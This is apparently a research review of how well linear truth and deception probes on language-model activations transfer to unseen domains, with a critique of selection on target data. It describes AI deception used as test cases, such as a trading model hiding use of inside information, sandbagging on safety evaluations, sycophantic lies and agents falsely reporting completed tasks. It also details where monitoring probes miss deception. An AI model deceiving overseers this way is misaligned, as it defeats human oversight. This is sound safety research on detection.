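Wagner (2024), in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, took the opposite approach and trained each probe on a single dataset. Eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat gave 1,440 probes, and Wagner scored each of them on all 18 datasets. The measure was recovered accuracy:

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best probe trained on the target

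Wagner caps this ratio at 100%. To get the denominator, Wagner trained a probe on the target dataset for every method and layer, picked the one that did best on validation examples, and measured its accuracy on test examples.

In layers 13 and above, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%. Probes from the three earlier layers did poorly. If none of them passed 80%, the share over all ten layers is about 25%. The best probe, which used a difference of averages and was trained at layer 21 on a text-classification dataset, recovered 92.8% on average.

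These percentages make transfer look better than it is, because guessing doesn't score zero. If the best probe trained on a two-way target is 95% accurate, a transferred probe needs only 76% accuracy to recover 80%, and a coin flip recovers 53%. If the best probe is 62.5% accurate, a coin flip recovers 80%. When readers raised this, Wagner replied that the denominators had looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them. Subtracting chance from both accuracies would correct for guessing, and the 76% probe in the first example would then recover 58%.

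Chance may also be too low a baseline. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a reanalysis of one of the methods that Wagner used, reports that random linear probes average 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. If the best probe had 95% accuracy, a random probe with 75% would have a recovered accuracy of 79%. Interpreting the 36% therefore requires knowing how many random probes pass the same threshold.

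The 92.8% figure has a separate problem, because Wagner used the same 18 datasets to pick the best probe and to score it. Wagner compared the probes in pairs on validation examples, counting only datasets that neither probe had trained on, and then scored the winner on new test examples from the same 18 datasets. In DomainBed's terms this is oracle selection, so 92.8% describes the winner's performance on those 18 domains and doesn't estimate its performance on a new one.

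The inflation from chance is probably small, since Wagner found that changing the winning probe's method, layer or training dataset made little difference. It is harder to know whether the same probe would have won on different targets. The 36% doesn't depend on picking a winner, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

A nested version would need almost no new computation. Wagner could remove one dataset and every probe trained on it, choose the best remaining probe using the other 17 datasets, score it on the removed dataset, and repeat this for all 18. Removing several related datasets together would be an even better test, because a dataset is only partly unseen if its prompt template also appears in the selection data. The 18 datasets come from three papers with different templates, and their transfer scores form three matching clusters.

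### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, changed the kind of truth as well as the subject. They built datasets for five types:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides
- empirical: Paris is the capital of France
- logical: if a = b and b = c, then a = c
- fictional: Peter Pan can fly
- ethical: whether an action is wrong

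They added two datasets of lies. For the sycophantic lies, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. The second answer counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert preferred the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the expert in both cases.

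In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored above 0.95 AUROC. Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. In the worst transfer, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types.

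Those failures result partly from how the data was labelled. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on the expectation-inverted data, because the labels reverse literal truth. A probe that scored 0.28 would score 0.72 with its sign flipped, so it carries some information about truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the opposite convention. They had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and wanted probes to flag the resulting falsehoods. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona prompt. A probe could hardly pass both tests, so anyone claiming that a probe generalizes to unseen role-play has to specify which behaviour counts as a lie.

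The sycophancy labels are uncertain too. A model that switches to an expert's answer may have changed its mind, in which case a truth probe has no lie to detect. The model switched more often when it was less confident, which is consistent with a change of mind. Ying and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only confident answers, or only originally correct ones, and got similar results with both filters.

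#### Which results the choice of settings affects

Ying and colleagues used logistic regression on layer 33, with the average over tokens. They chose this setup in three steps, looking each time for the highest AUROC when training on one truth type and testing on another. They first compared layers and kept the five best, then tried three types of probe and three ways of handling tokens on those five, and finally tuned the regularization.

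The transfer scores among the five truth types therefore come from the same comparisons used to choose the settings. Some scores are so high that transfer at layer 33 isn't in doubt, such as 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. But a builder with only definitional statements couldn't have used the other four types to find layer 33. A clean estimate would require choosing the settings on four types and testing on the fifth, with each type held out once.

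This problem doesn't affect the scores of about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, or the results on three deception benchmarks in the study, because none of those datasets influenced the settings. The score of 0.28 comes from a test on the truth types, but the search favoured settings that work on those types, so it can't have caused the low score. Other settings might still have done better on lying. In most models, transfer between the truth types and sycophancy peaks once in the middle layers and again in the late layers, and a search on truth types won't necessarily find the best layer for sycophancy.

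Regularization also affects the study's claim that training a model to be a chat assistant separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. In Llama-70B, probes trained on truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 after. For two Qwen models, the corresponding drop in alignment appears only at a regularization strength of 1, not at the 0.0001 chosen using the truth types. The Qwen result would be more convincing if the strength had been fixed in advance.

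### What joint training shows

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together. It scored well on new examples from every domain, including both kinds of lying. They conclude that all the domains share a direction that the other probes failed to find.

The first half of that conclusion follows directly, because the joint probe is a single list of weights that separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, in every domain on examples it didn't train on. But it had labelled examples from every domain, so we can't infer from its scores what a builder would find without them. In the calculation for negated statements, for example, the direction g separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, but a builder with only affirmative statements gets g + q and needs labelled negated statements to remove q.

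A shared direction also needn't correspond to a shared concept. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations indicates truth in factual statements and stays constant in sycophantic ones, while the second does the reverse. A probe that adds the two coordinates works on both domains. On a third domain, where truth appears only in the third coordinate, it does no better than chance. Activations in the 70-billion-parameter model have 8,192 coordinates, more than enough to combine a separate feature for each of ten datasets. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be such combinations of domain-specific ones.

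The joint probe's scores count as results from training on the target. For a claim about unseen lies, the relevant score is how well a probe trained without sycophantic examples does on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues similarly warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

### Probe geometry explains transfer afterwards

A builder might hope to predict transfer by comparing the directions of two probes. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues found that it explained only 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the target data explained 98%. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, this Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

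cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The whole expression is therefore the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same target examples.

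Weighting by the data's covariance can reverse the sign of the cosine between two probes. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, which suggests that they are opposites. Their Mahalanobis cosine is +0.98, because the second coordinate hardly varies and the probes rank examples almost identically.

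Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relation to AUROC is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes on the target, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target probe also separates its own classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line:

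| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

R² stayed above 0.93 in experiments across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including some on gender and general language tasks. It fell to 0.79 when the target probe was a difference of averages. It fell to 0.84 in simulations with classes of very unequal size, which matters for monitoring because harmful conversations are rare.

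The formula can't choose a probe for an unseen domain because it needs w_B, a probe trained on labelled target examples, and Σ, which is computed from target activations. Anyone with those labels could measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Despite its high R², the formula can therefore explain why a probe transferred or failed only once target data are available. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte state this limitation and suggest estimating w_B without labels. That would still require examples from the target, so it would be domain adaptation.

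### Harder tasks and added instructions

The domains in these studies differ in subject and in kind of truth, but a deployed model is also given harder problems and different prompts. Poulis and colleagues varied both difficulty and prompts. Their factual tasks range from identifying one city's location to counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, and their arithmetic tasks use one to three operations.

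Probes could read truth from early to middle layers for simple facts, but only from much later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. Difficulty limited transfer even within one subject. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on counting over five scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore held information that the transferred probe missed. Harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length.

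In another test, each statement came after a question asking whether it was correct. For simple facts, probes trained with this question were almost perpendicular to probes trained without it. That comparison used ordinary cosine similarity, which can mislead, so the transfer scores are better evidence. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy when tested with it. For simple facts the loss was sharp at certain layers, and for counting it was large across all layers.

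Including the question in both training and testing sometimes helped. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 with it. A builder who tries several prompts and keeps the one that transfers best is using the target data to make the choice, as when choosing a layer this way, so the prompt should also be fixed in advance.

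### One general direction or several narrower ones

Some of this evidence suggests that models have a general truth direction. Probes transfer between very different topics, accuracy on unseen tasks rises with the number of training tasks, and Marks and Tegmark found better transfer in larger models. If so, a probe that fails to transfer has learned features of its training data along with the general direction, and training on more varied data should correct the problem.

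Other evidence suggests that models have several narrower truth directions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds separate directions for different categories of fact in fourteen models. The directions are arranged similarly across models, so they are unlikely to be noise from fitting. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports more than 20 mutually perpendicular probes with similar accuracy on most datasets, so it is hard to call any one of them the truth direction. If there are several directions, a new kind of falsehood may depend on one that no amount of data from other kinds would reveal.

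Ying and colleagues argue that truth directions that work across domains exist alongside directions specific to one domain. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions worked across all domains. After removing these and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they could still train probes that performed well on one domain and close to chance on the rest.

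Both readings are compatible with a successful joint probe and with failed transfer between two particular domains. They predict different scores on a domain held out of training and selection as the other domains become more varied. If a general direction dominates, the held-out score should approach that of a probe trained on that domain. The evidence from ordinary factual tasks suggests that it does, though accuracy near 70% leaves much unexplained. For sycophantic lying, probes trained on truth types scored between about 0.55 and 0.62 on the 70-billion-parameter chat model, compared with more than 0.95 for a probe trained on sycophancy. The decisive experiment would be to train a probe on every other domain, including the other kinds of lying, and fix the layer and regularization before scoring any sycophantic examples.

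## Deception probes: from instructed lies to insider trading and sandbagging

A deception probe has to do more than separate true statements from false ones, because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes trained on very simple examples could detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic scenarios. In one scenario, the model acts as a stock trader and can conceal that it traded on inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

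Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on the evaluation datasets. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses with a threshold set for 1% false alarms on chat unrelated to deception. The researchers still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defence. Later tests of similar probes gave much lower scores, so the details of the training data, the selection and the threshold matter.

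### Training on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried two training sets, one of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios and one of paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same paired design and describes it in detail. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers then insert the same true fact as the model's answer after both prompts and train the probe to tell which instruction came before it.

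The probe skips the last five tokens of the answer, so its input might end at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the sentence true or false. Because the remaining words are identical in the true and false versions, the probe can't use the content of the answer as a shortcut. It can still learn another feature of the instructions, such as the request to play a character. Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

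The wording of the instructions is also an important setting. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama-3.3-70B. The layer explained only 2.7% and 5.8%, although the Gemma comparison covered just three layers. Choosing the instructions by their results on insider trading would therefore be selection on the target.

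### Did the test sets influence the probe?

The abstract of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' paper gives results for a single probe but doesn't describe how they chose its layer, training set or type. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the original probe read layer 22 of 80, and that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared logistic regression with other types of probe. Neither account establishes whether the test sets influenced these choices. If the test sets did, the results don't estimate performance on an unseen domain.

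Choosing between two training sets would inflate the results very little. If two probes are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the better score will be too high by about 0.006 on average. Choosing a layer can matter far more. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on instructed pairs, using the same Llama model, and tested them on lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But in an insider-trading test, the layer 40 probe ranked honest answers above lies. A builder would need target data to know which layer to avoid for each test.

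How the roleplay data was used also needs checking. It was one of the two candidate training sets, and Bajwa and Poesio cite an AUROC of 0.964 for the original probe on roleplay. This score is evidence of transfer if it comes from the instructed-pair probe and roleplay played no part in selecting that probe, but it is the result of oracle selection if roleplay helped choose the layer.

### A threshold set on unrelated chat

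Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations and a 95% to 99% detection rate on deceptive responses in the test scenarios. Neither figure covers honest responses in those scenarios, such as a trading agent's admission that it used a tip. An operator who monitors trading agents would need to know how often the probe flags such honest responses.

A high AUROC doesn't answer that question. Suppose 95% of deceptive responses score 10 and the rest score 5, while 80% of honest responses in the same scenario score 8 and the rest score 3. With a threshold of 7, the probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses. Its AUROC is

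0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96

but it flags 80% of the honest ones. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that the original probe behaved this way. It shows why the report should include a false-alarm rate for honest responses in each test scenario.

A threshold from unrelated chat can also be too high. Al Zami and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The layer-40 probe that scored 0.936 on lies about hazardous knowledge then caught none of those 139 lies. When they set a separate threshold for each dataset, flagging 1% of its own honest answers, the probe caught about 32% of the lies across the benchmark. This is a fairer measure of how well the probe separates lies from honest answers in the same setting, but it requires honest examples from the target dataset.

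### Weaker transfer in later tests

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on instructed pairs with Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training pairs, so the test sets had no influence on it. Three probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on new instructed pairs. Four scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples in which the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the background information differs. On 742 roleplay examples, where the answers themselves differ, the best probe scored 0.706.

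Bajwa and Poesio selected their layer cleanly, taking the earliest one with the highest AUROC on the training pairs, layer 12. But AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and such small differences are very weak evidence of which layer will work on roleplay.

Another test used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of the original datasets (roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging). Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two, which gave 30 transfer scores. The layer was fixed at the same relative depth as in the original study. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets.

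The mean of 0.468 is close to chance, but the five probes trained on roleplay were consistently wrong on sandbagging, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273 and averaging 0.21. Reversing their scores would raise that average to 0.79, but a builder would need target labels to know to reverse them. The other 25 transfer scores average about 0.52.

#### Model size

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap between their 0.706 on roleplay and the original 0.964. This is plausible, since Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions also transferred better in larger models. But the two roleplay tests also differed in where the responses came from. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written itself. Bajwa and Poesio's smaller model only read the answers it was tested on, one honest and one deceptive for each of 371 scenarios. The five-model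 test also gave small models text written by the larger one. A model's activations may differ between reading another model's lie and writing its own.

Using a large model doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer to other datasets. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes with Llama-3.3-70B on one dataset at a time and tested them on five others. Mean AUROC was 0.983 on the training dataset and 0.732 on the others, and six of the 30 transfer scores were below chance. To isolate the effect of model size, a study would need to test models of several sizes with the same examples and the same selection rule, and also have each model write its own responses.

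#### Dataset design

*Rift* (2026) reports that, in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, a probe trained on lies about one topic (geography, science or history) had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. However, all three datasets shared a format, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this surface structure, so the result shows transfer to new topics but not to new formats.

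A probe's failure to transfer is hard to interpret when the format changes along with the kind of deception. The original roleplay data consist of free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging data consist of multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on new sandbagging examples in all five small models, including the smallest. These scores may mean that deception is easy to detect in the sandbagging data, or that the two classes differ in some simple feature of the answers. A roleplay probe could fail on sandbagging because of the format, the kind of deception, or both.

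Wording alone can produce a high score. In Al Zami and colleagues' test on hazardous knowledge, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Random directions in the layer-40 activations reached 0.926 at the 97.5th percentile, barely below the probe's 0.936. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only lies and honest answers with identical wording, the probe scored 0.779 and the random directions reached 0.733.

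Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used purpose-built datasets to compare instructed and spontaneous deception. Every prompt contained a scenario and a relevant fact, but some told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

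The 0.918 isn't a clean estimate of performance on an unseen domain. Luikham reports layer 35 because probes performed best at that layer, and trained the instructed-deception probes on the last token of the prompt because that gave their best scores on spontaneous deception. These probes also did much worse on a harder test, which required telling fabrication, omission and honesty apart. They correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications, 39% of omissions and 99.5% of honest answers, and labeled most of the deceptive answers honest.

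#### Pooling and averaging test sets

A study's headline number also depends on how the researchers combine test sets. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe on the pooled test data had an AUROC of 0.722. It scored above 0.95 on AI Liar and 0.706 on roleplay, so a simple average of its two scores would be at least 0.83.

The pooled figure is lower because roleplay dominates it. AI Liar has 27 examples of each class and roleplay has 371, so pooling them gives 398 × 398 = 158,404 pairs of one honest and one deceptive example. Both examples come from roleplay in 87% of the pairs and from AI Liar in 0.5%. The rest compare examples across the two datasets, so the pooled figure also depends on whether scores in the two datasets have a similar range. Neither way of combining the datasets shows that the probe worked on one and mostly failed on the other.

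Natarajan and colleagues ran a broader test, using ten datasets. Their baseline probe, trained with the original instructions on Gemma 2 9B, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. But its scores varied widely, from 0.374 on a set of lies about known facts to 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone, with 0.518 on sandbagging.

They then used target labels to select probes in two ways. First, they chose a single probe using 50 labelled examples from each of three evaluation datasets, and it averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets. They excluded those examples from testing, but only the other seven datasets were unseen. Second, they chose the best probe for each dataset, which raised the mean to 0.797. They correctly call this a post-hoc oracle. Even with labels from three of the targets, the single probe achieved 0.032 of the oracle's 0.108 gain, or about 30%.

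Part of the oracle's advantage is real, since the probe Natarajan and colleagues chose on one half of a dataset also ranked first among 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. This supports choosing different probes for different threats when labels are available. They also generated test data for 16 named types of deception, and for 12 of them the probe designed for that type beat the baseline. An operator who knows the type in advance may therefore be able to choose a probe without target labels, although this test data also came from explicit instructions to deceive.

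#### Less artificial deception

Most of these tests use staged deception, and Smith and colleagues doubt that roleplay shows strategic intent. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Probes trained on unrelated truthfulness data were about as accurate as asking the censored model to classify its own responses, and took less compute to run. This is a more demanding comparison than chance, because anyone can ask the model without training a probe. But Casademunt and colleagues tuned their techniques on ten questions from the same collection as the 90 test questions, so anything they tuned this way used data from the target distribution.

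*Telling FIBS* trains larger probes on 28 varied families of data and reports AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks of sabotage by AI agents. However, it uses a more specific follow-up question on the second benchmark because less specific ones caused false alarms there.

### Separating source-only results from target-guided ones

Yoo and Skapars give a good example of how to report these different uses of target data. Their source dataset has 371 roleplay responses. They removed 140 ambiguous ones, leaving 59 honest and 172 deceptive. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over each response, rescaled them using only the source data, and calculated 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the source activations vary most. For three of the four kinds of probe below, all the weights come from roleplay data, and the probes differ only in which components they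 use.

| Probe | Use of target labels | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, full activations | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from a language model's ratings | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by a search on the target | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, all 100 components | To fit weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

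The target-guided search starts with no components. At each step, it tries adding each remaining component in turn, training a probe on the source data each time, and keeps the component that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. It stops when the gain is 0.001 or less. To choose 15 components this way, Yoo and Skapars compared about 1,400 probes. They ran the search on four fifths of the target data and scored the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. They never used the same example for both selection and scoring in a run, but the result is still only an upper bound on transfer.

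To select components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. For each component, the model read the eight source examples with the highest activations and the eight with the lowest, and described the contrast. It then rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component got more than 6, so they kept the 19 that got 6 in two separate runs. These did better than the 19 components with the most variance, which suggests that the ratings helped beyond reducing the number of components.

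Yoo and Skapars measure the improvement as a share of the gap between the source-only probe and the target-guided search:

share closed = (label-free − source-only) / (target-guided − source-only)

For insider-trading reports, the share is (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.175 / 0.223, or 78%. For sandbagging, it is (0.662 − 0.606) / (0.832 − 0.606) = 0.056 / 0.226, or 25%. Measured against the probes trained on the target instead, the shares would be 76% and 21%. The AUROCs should appear beside such percentages, because a share doesn't show how good the resulting probe is. With an AUROC of 0.662, the sandbagging probe still ranks about a third of the pairs incorrectly.

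Yoo and Skapars also tested a second insider-trading dataset, in which the model has already hidden its use of inside information and must then confirm or deny that use. The source-only probe did well there, so they call the comparison uninformative instead of counting it as a success.

#### Where the layer came from

Yoo and Skapars read layer 15 because it had the highest cross-domain AUROC in Ying and colleagues' study. Borrowing a setting can bring in target data unnoticed, but Ying and colleagues describe tuning their probes on true and false statements, not on insider trading or sandbagging. By their account, then, the layer wasn't chosen on Yoo and Skapars' targets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they tuned only the layer and kept the probe type and averaging from the larger model. The layer choice still depended on more than roleplay data, so the true and false statements should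 count as additional source domains.

On the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a roleplay probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging in Yoo and Skapars' study and 0.157 in the five-model test. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since the probe in the five-model test read a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model. But the two tests also used different numbers of labelled responses, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the layer without a direct comparison.

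The label-free result is compromised if Yoo and Skapars revised the rating instructions after seeing target scores. The method has also been tried with only one source dataset and one model, so the 78% may be specific to that combination. The next test should use a new kind of deception, with the instructions, cutoff and layer fixed in advance.

Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test on a different method. Their main detector partly relies on the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive and honest characters. On the five benchmark datasets for Llama, it averaged 0.906, compared with 0.778 for an ordinary probe trained on instructed pairs. They then fixed a protocol before reading any test data from a lie-detection competition. On eight of the competition's datasets, their detector averaged 0.657 and the ordinary probe 0.784. The competition used other models, so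 the drop may not be due to prior exposure to the benchmark. But the ranking of the two methods reversed, which could not be seen from the benchmark results alone.

### High AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can detect misleading reports by AI agents that carry out everyday tasks, such as deleting emails or returning a purchase. An agent might claim to have deleted messages after its attempts failed. A language model judged each report against the record of what the agent had done. The researchers then fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probes therefore detect signs of deception in the activations of a model that reads the transcript, not in those of the agent that wrote it.

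On transcripts from Gemini, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The test had 37 deceptive transcripts and 295 others. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe caught only 7 of the deceptive transcripts (18.9%). It caught 21 (56.8%) at 2% false alarms and all 37 at 5%. Because there were so few deceptive transcripts, the 18.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 34%.

A few high-scoring honest transcripts can produce this combination. The test data contain 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe ranks about 229 of them incorrectly. If seven honest transcripts all scored above the same 30 deceptive ones, they would account for 210 of those errors. A threshold above those seven scores would miss all 30 deceptive transcripts, even though the probe ranks nearly all pairs correctly.

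Zhang and colleagues set thresholds per neutral turn but counted detections per transcript, so the false-alarm rate per transcript could be higher than the 1% or 5% set per turn. Transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest transcripts of that length, and a 5% rate would flag 56%. False alarms probably cluster in a few transcripts, which would make these shares lower. If the AUROC uses the same transcript scores as the detection rates, the 1% threshold flags at most seven of the 295 other transcripts, or 2.4%. The AUROC sets no such limit at the 5% threshold, so the 100% detection rate could come with many false alarms.

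Zhang and colleagues trained on real transcripts from the benchmark as well as synthetic dialogues, so a shift to an entirely new domain can't explain the low detection rate at 1%. To evaluate the probe as a monitor, they would need to report the share of honest transcripts flagged at each threshold, then measure that share and the detection rate again on agents and tasks absent from the training data.

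## Probes for high-stakes conversations: development data from the test sources

Deception probes are hard to test because researchers have few examples they can confidently label as deceptive. McKenzie and colleagues chose to detect high-stakes conversations, which are easier to find in existing data. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as medical or investment advice might. The researchers trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets. They describe most of their choices in enough detail for readers to work out which data influenced each one.

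### The training set and the six test datasets

GPT-4o generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. The messages vary in topic, tone, length and style, and are in English, French, German or Hindi. The six test datasets come from other sources, and each has equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples.

| Dataset | Contents | Development examples | Test examples |
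|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Machine-written conversations with tool calls | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 278 | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 274 | 86 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | none | 540 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | none | 1,513 |

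These datasets differ a lot from the training data. Synthetic messages average 99 tokens, while the averages for the test datasets range from 23 to 804. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of word frequencies from the training data, which is zero when the frequencies are identical, is between 0.82 and 2.50 for the test datasets and 0.02 for new synthetic messages. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets.

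### Choices made with and without target data

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B by five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic data, using an early probe design. A later run put layer 30 slightly ahead, but they kept layer 31. The choice relied on training-domain validation, since no outside dataset influenced it.

They chose the type of probe differently. They compared six types, including two that combine the tokens' scores in a weighted average:

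score = Σ αₛ (v·aₛ)

Here aₛ is the activation vector at token s, v is a learned list of weights, and the αₛ are positive and add up to 1. In the softmax probe, αₛ is proportional to exp(v·aₛ/5), so tokens with high scores count for more. The attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, and makes αₛ proportional to exp(q·aₛ), so a token can count heavily even if its own score is low. McKenzie and colleagues chose the attention probe because it had the highest mean AUROC, above 0.95, on the development splits.

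Selecting on the development splits is oracle selection for the four datasets that have them, because each dataset's development and test examples come from the same source, even though no example served as both. The same selection is legitimate for Mental Health and Aya Redteaming because neither dataset influenced it. For these two, the four development splits are extra source domains that the researchers used for selection instead of training.

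The development data may have influenced more than the choice of probe type. McKenzie and colleagues say they used these examples for "development iteration". They also describe a grid search over other settings but don't say which data they used to score it.

#### Results on the two groups of datasets

On the four datasets with development splits, the probes did about as well as the language-model monitors that McKenzie and colleagues used as baselines. On Aya Redteaming, one of the two datasets without a development split, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90 and clearly beat every baseline except Llama-3.3-70B. On Mental Health, the other, they did worse than every baseline, except that the softmax probe beat one fine-tuned model with a billion parameters.

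If selection on the four sources had greatly inflated the probes' results, we would expect their performance relative to the baselines to drop on both of the other datasets. It dropped on only one, but two datasets are too few to estimate the effect. The failure on Mental Health is still a reason for caution about unseen sources. McKenzie and colleagues can't fully explain it, though they found many false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?".

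### How much the choice of probe type can have mattered

Choosing the attention probe over the softmax probe can't have inflated the overall result, because the softmax probe scored slightly higher on the test datasets. Random error in the development scores didn't carry over to the test scores either, since the test examples were different. But a real advantage specific to those four sources can carry over.

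A later study makes it possible to look for such an advantage. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, retrained several types of probe on the same synthetic data, using three smaller models, and tested them on the same six datasets. They measured log-space AUROC, which covers false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the low rates more weight. These are the average scores for each group of datasets, in percent:

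| Model | Attention, four sources with development splits | Softmax, same four | Attention, other two sources | Softmax, same two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 74.5 | 52.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 | 74.4 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.6 | 75.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 |

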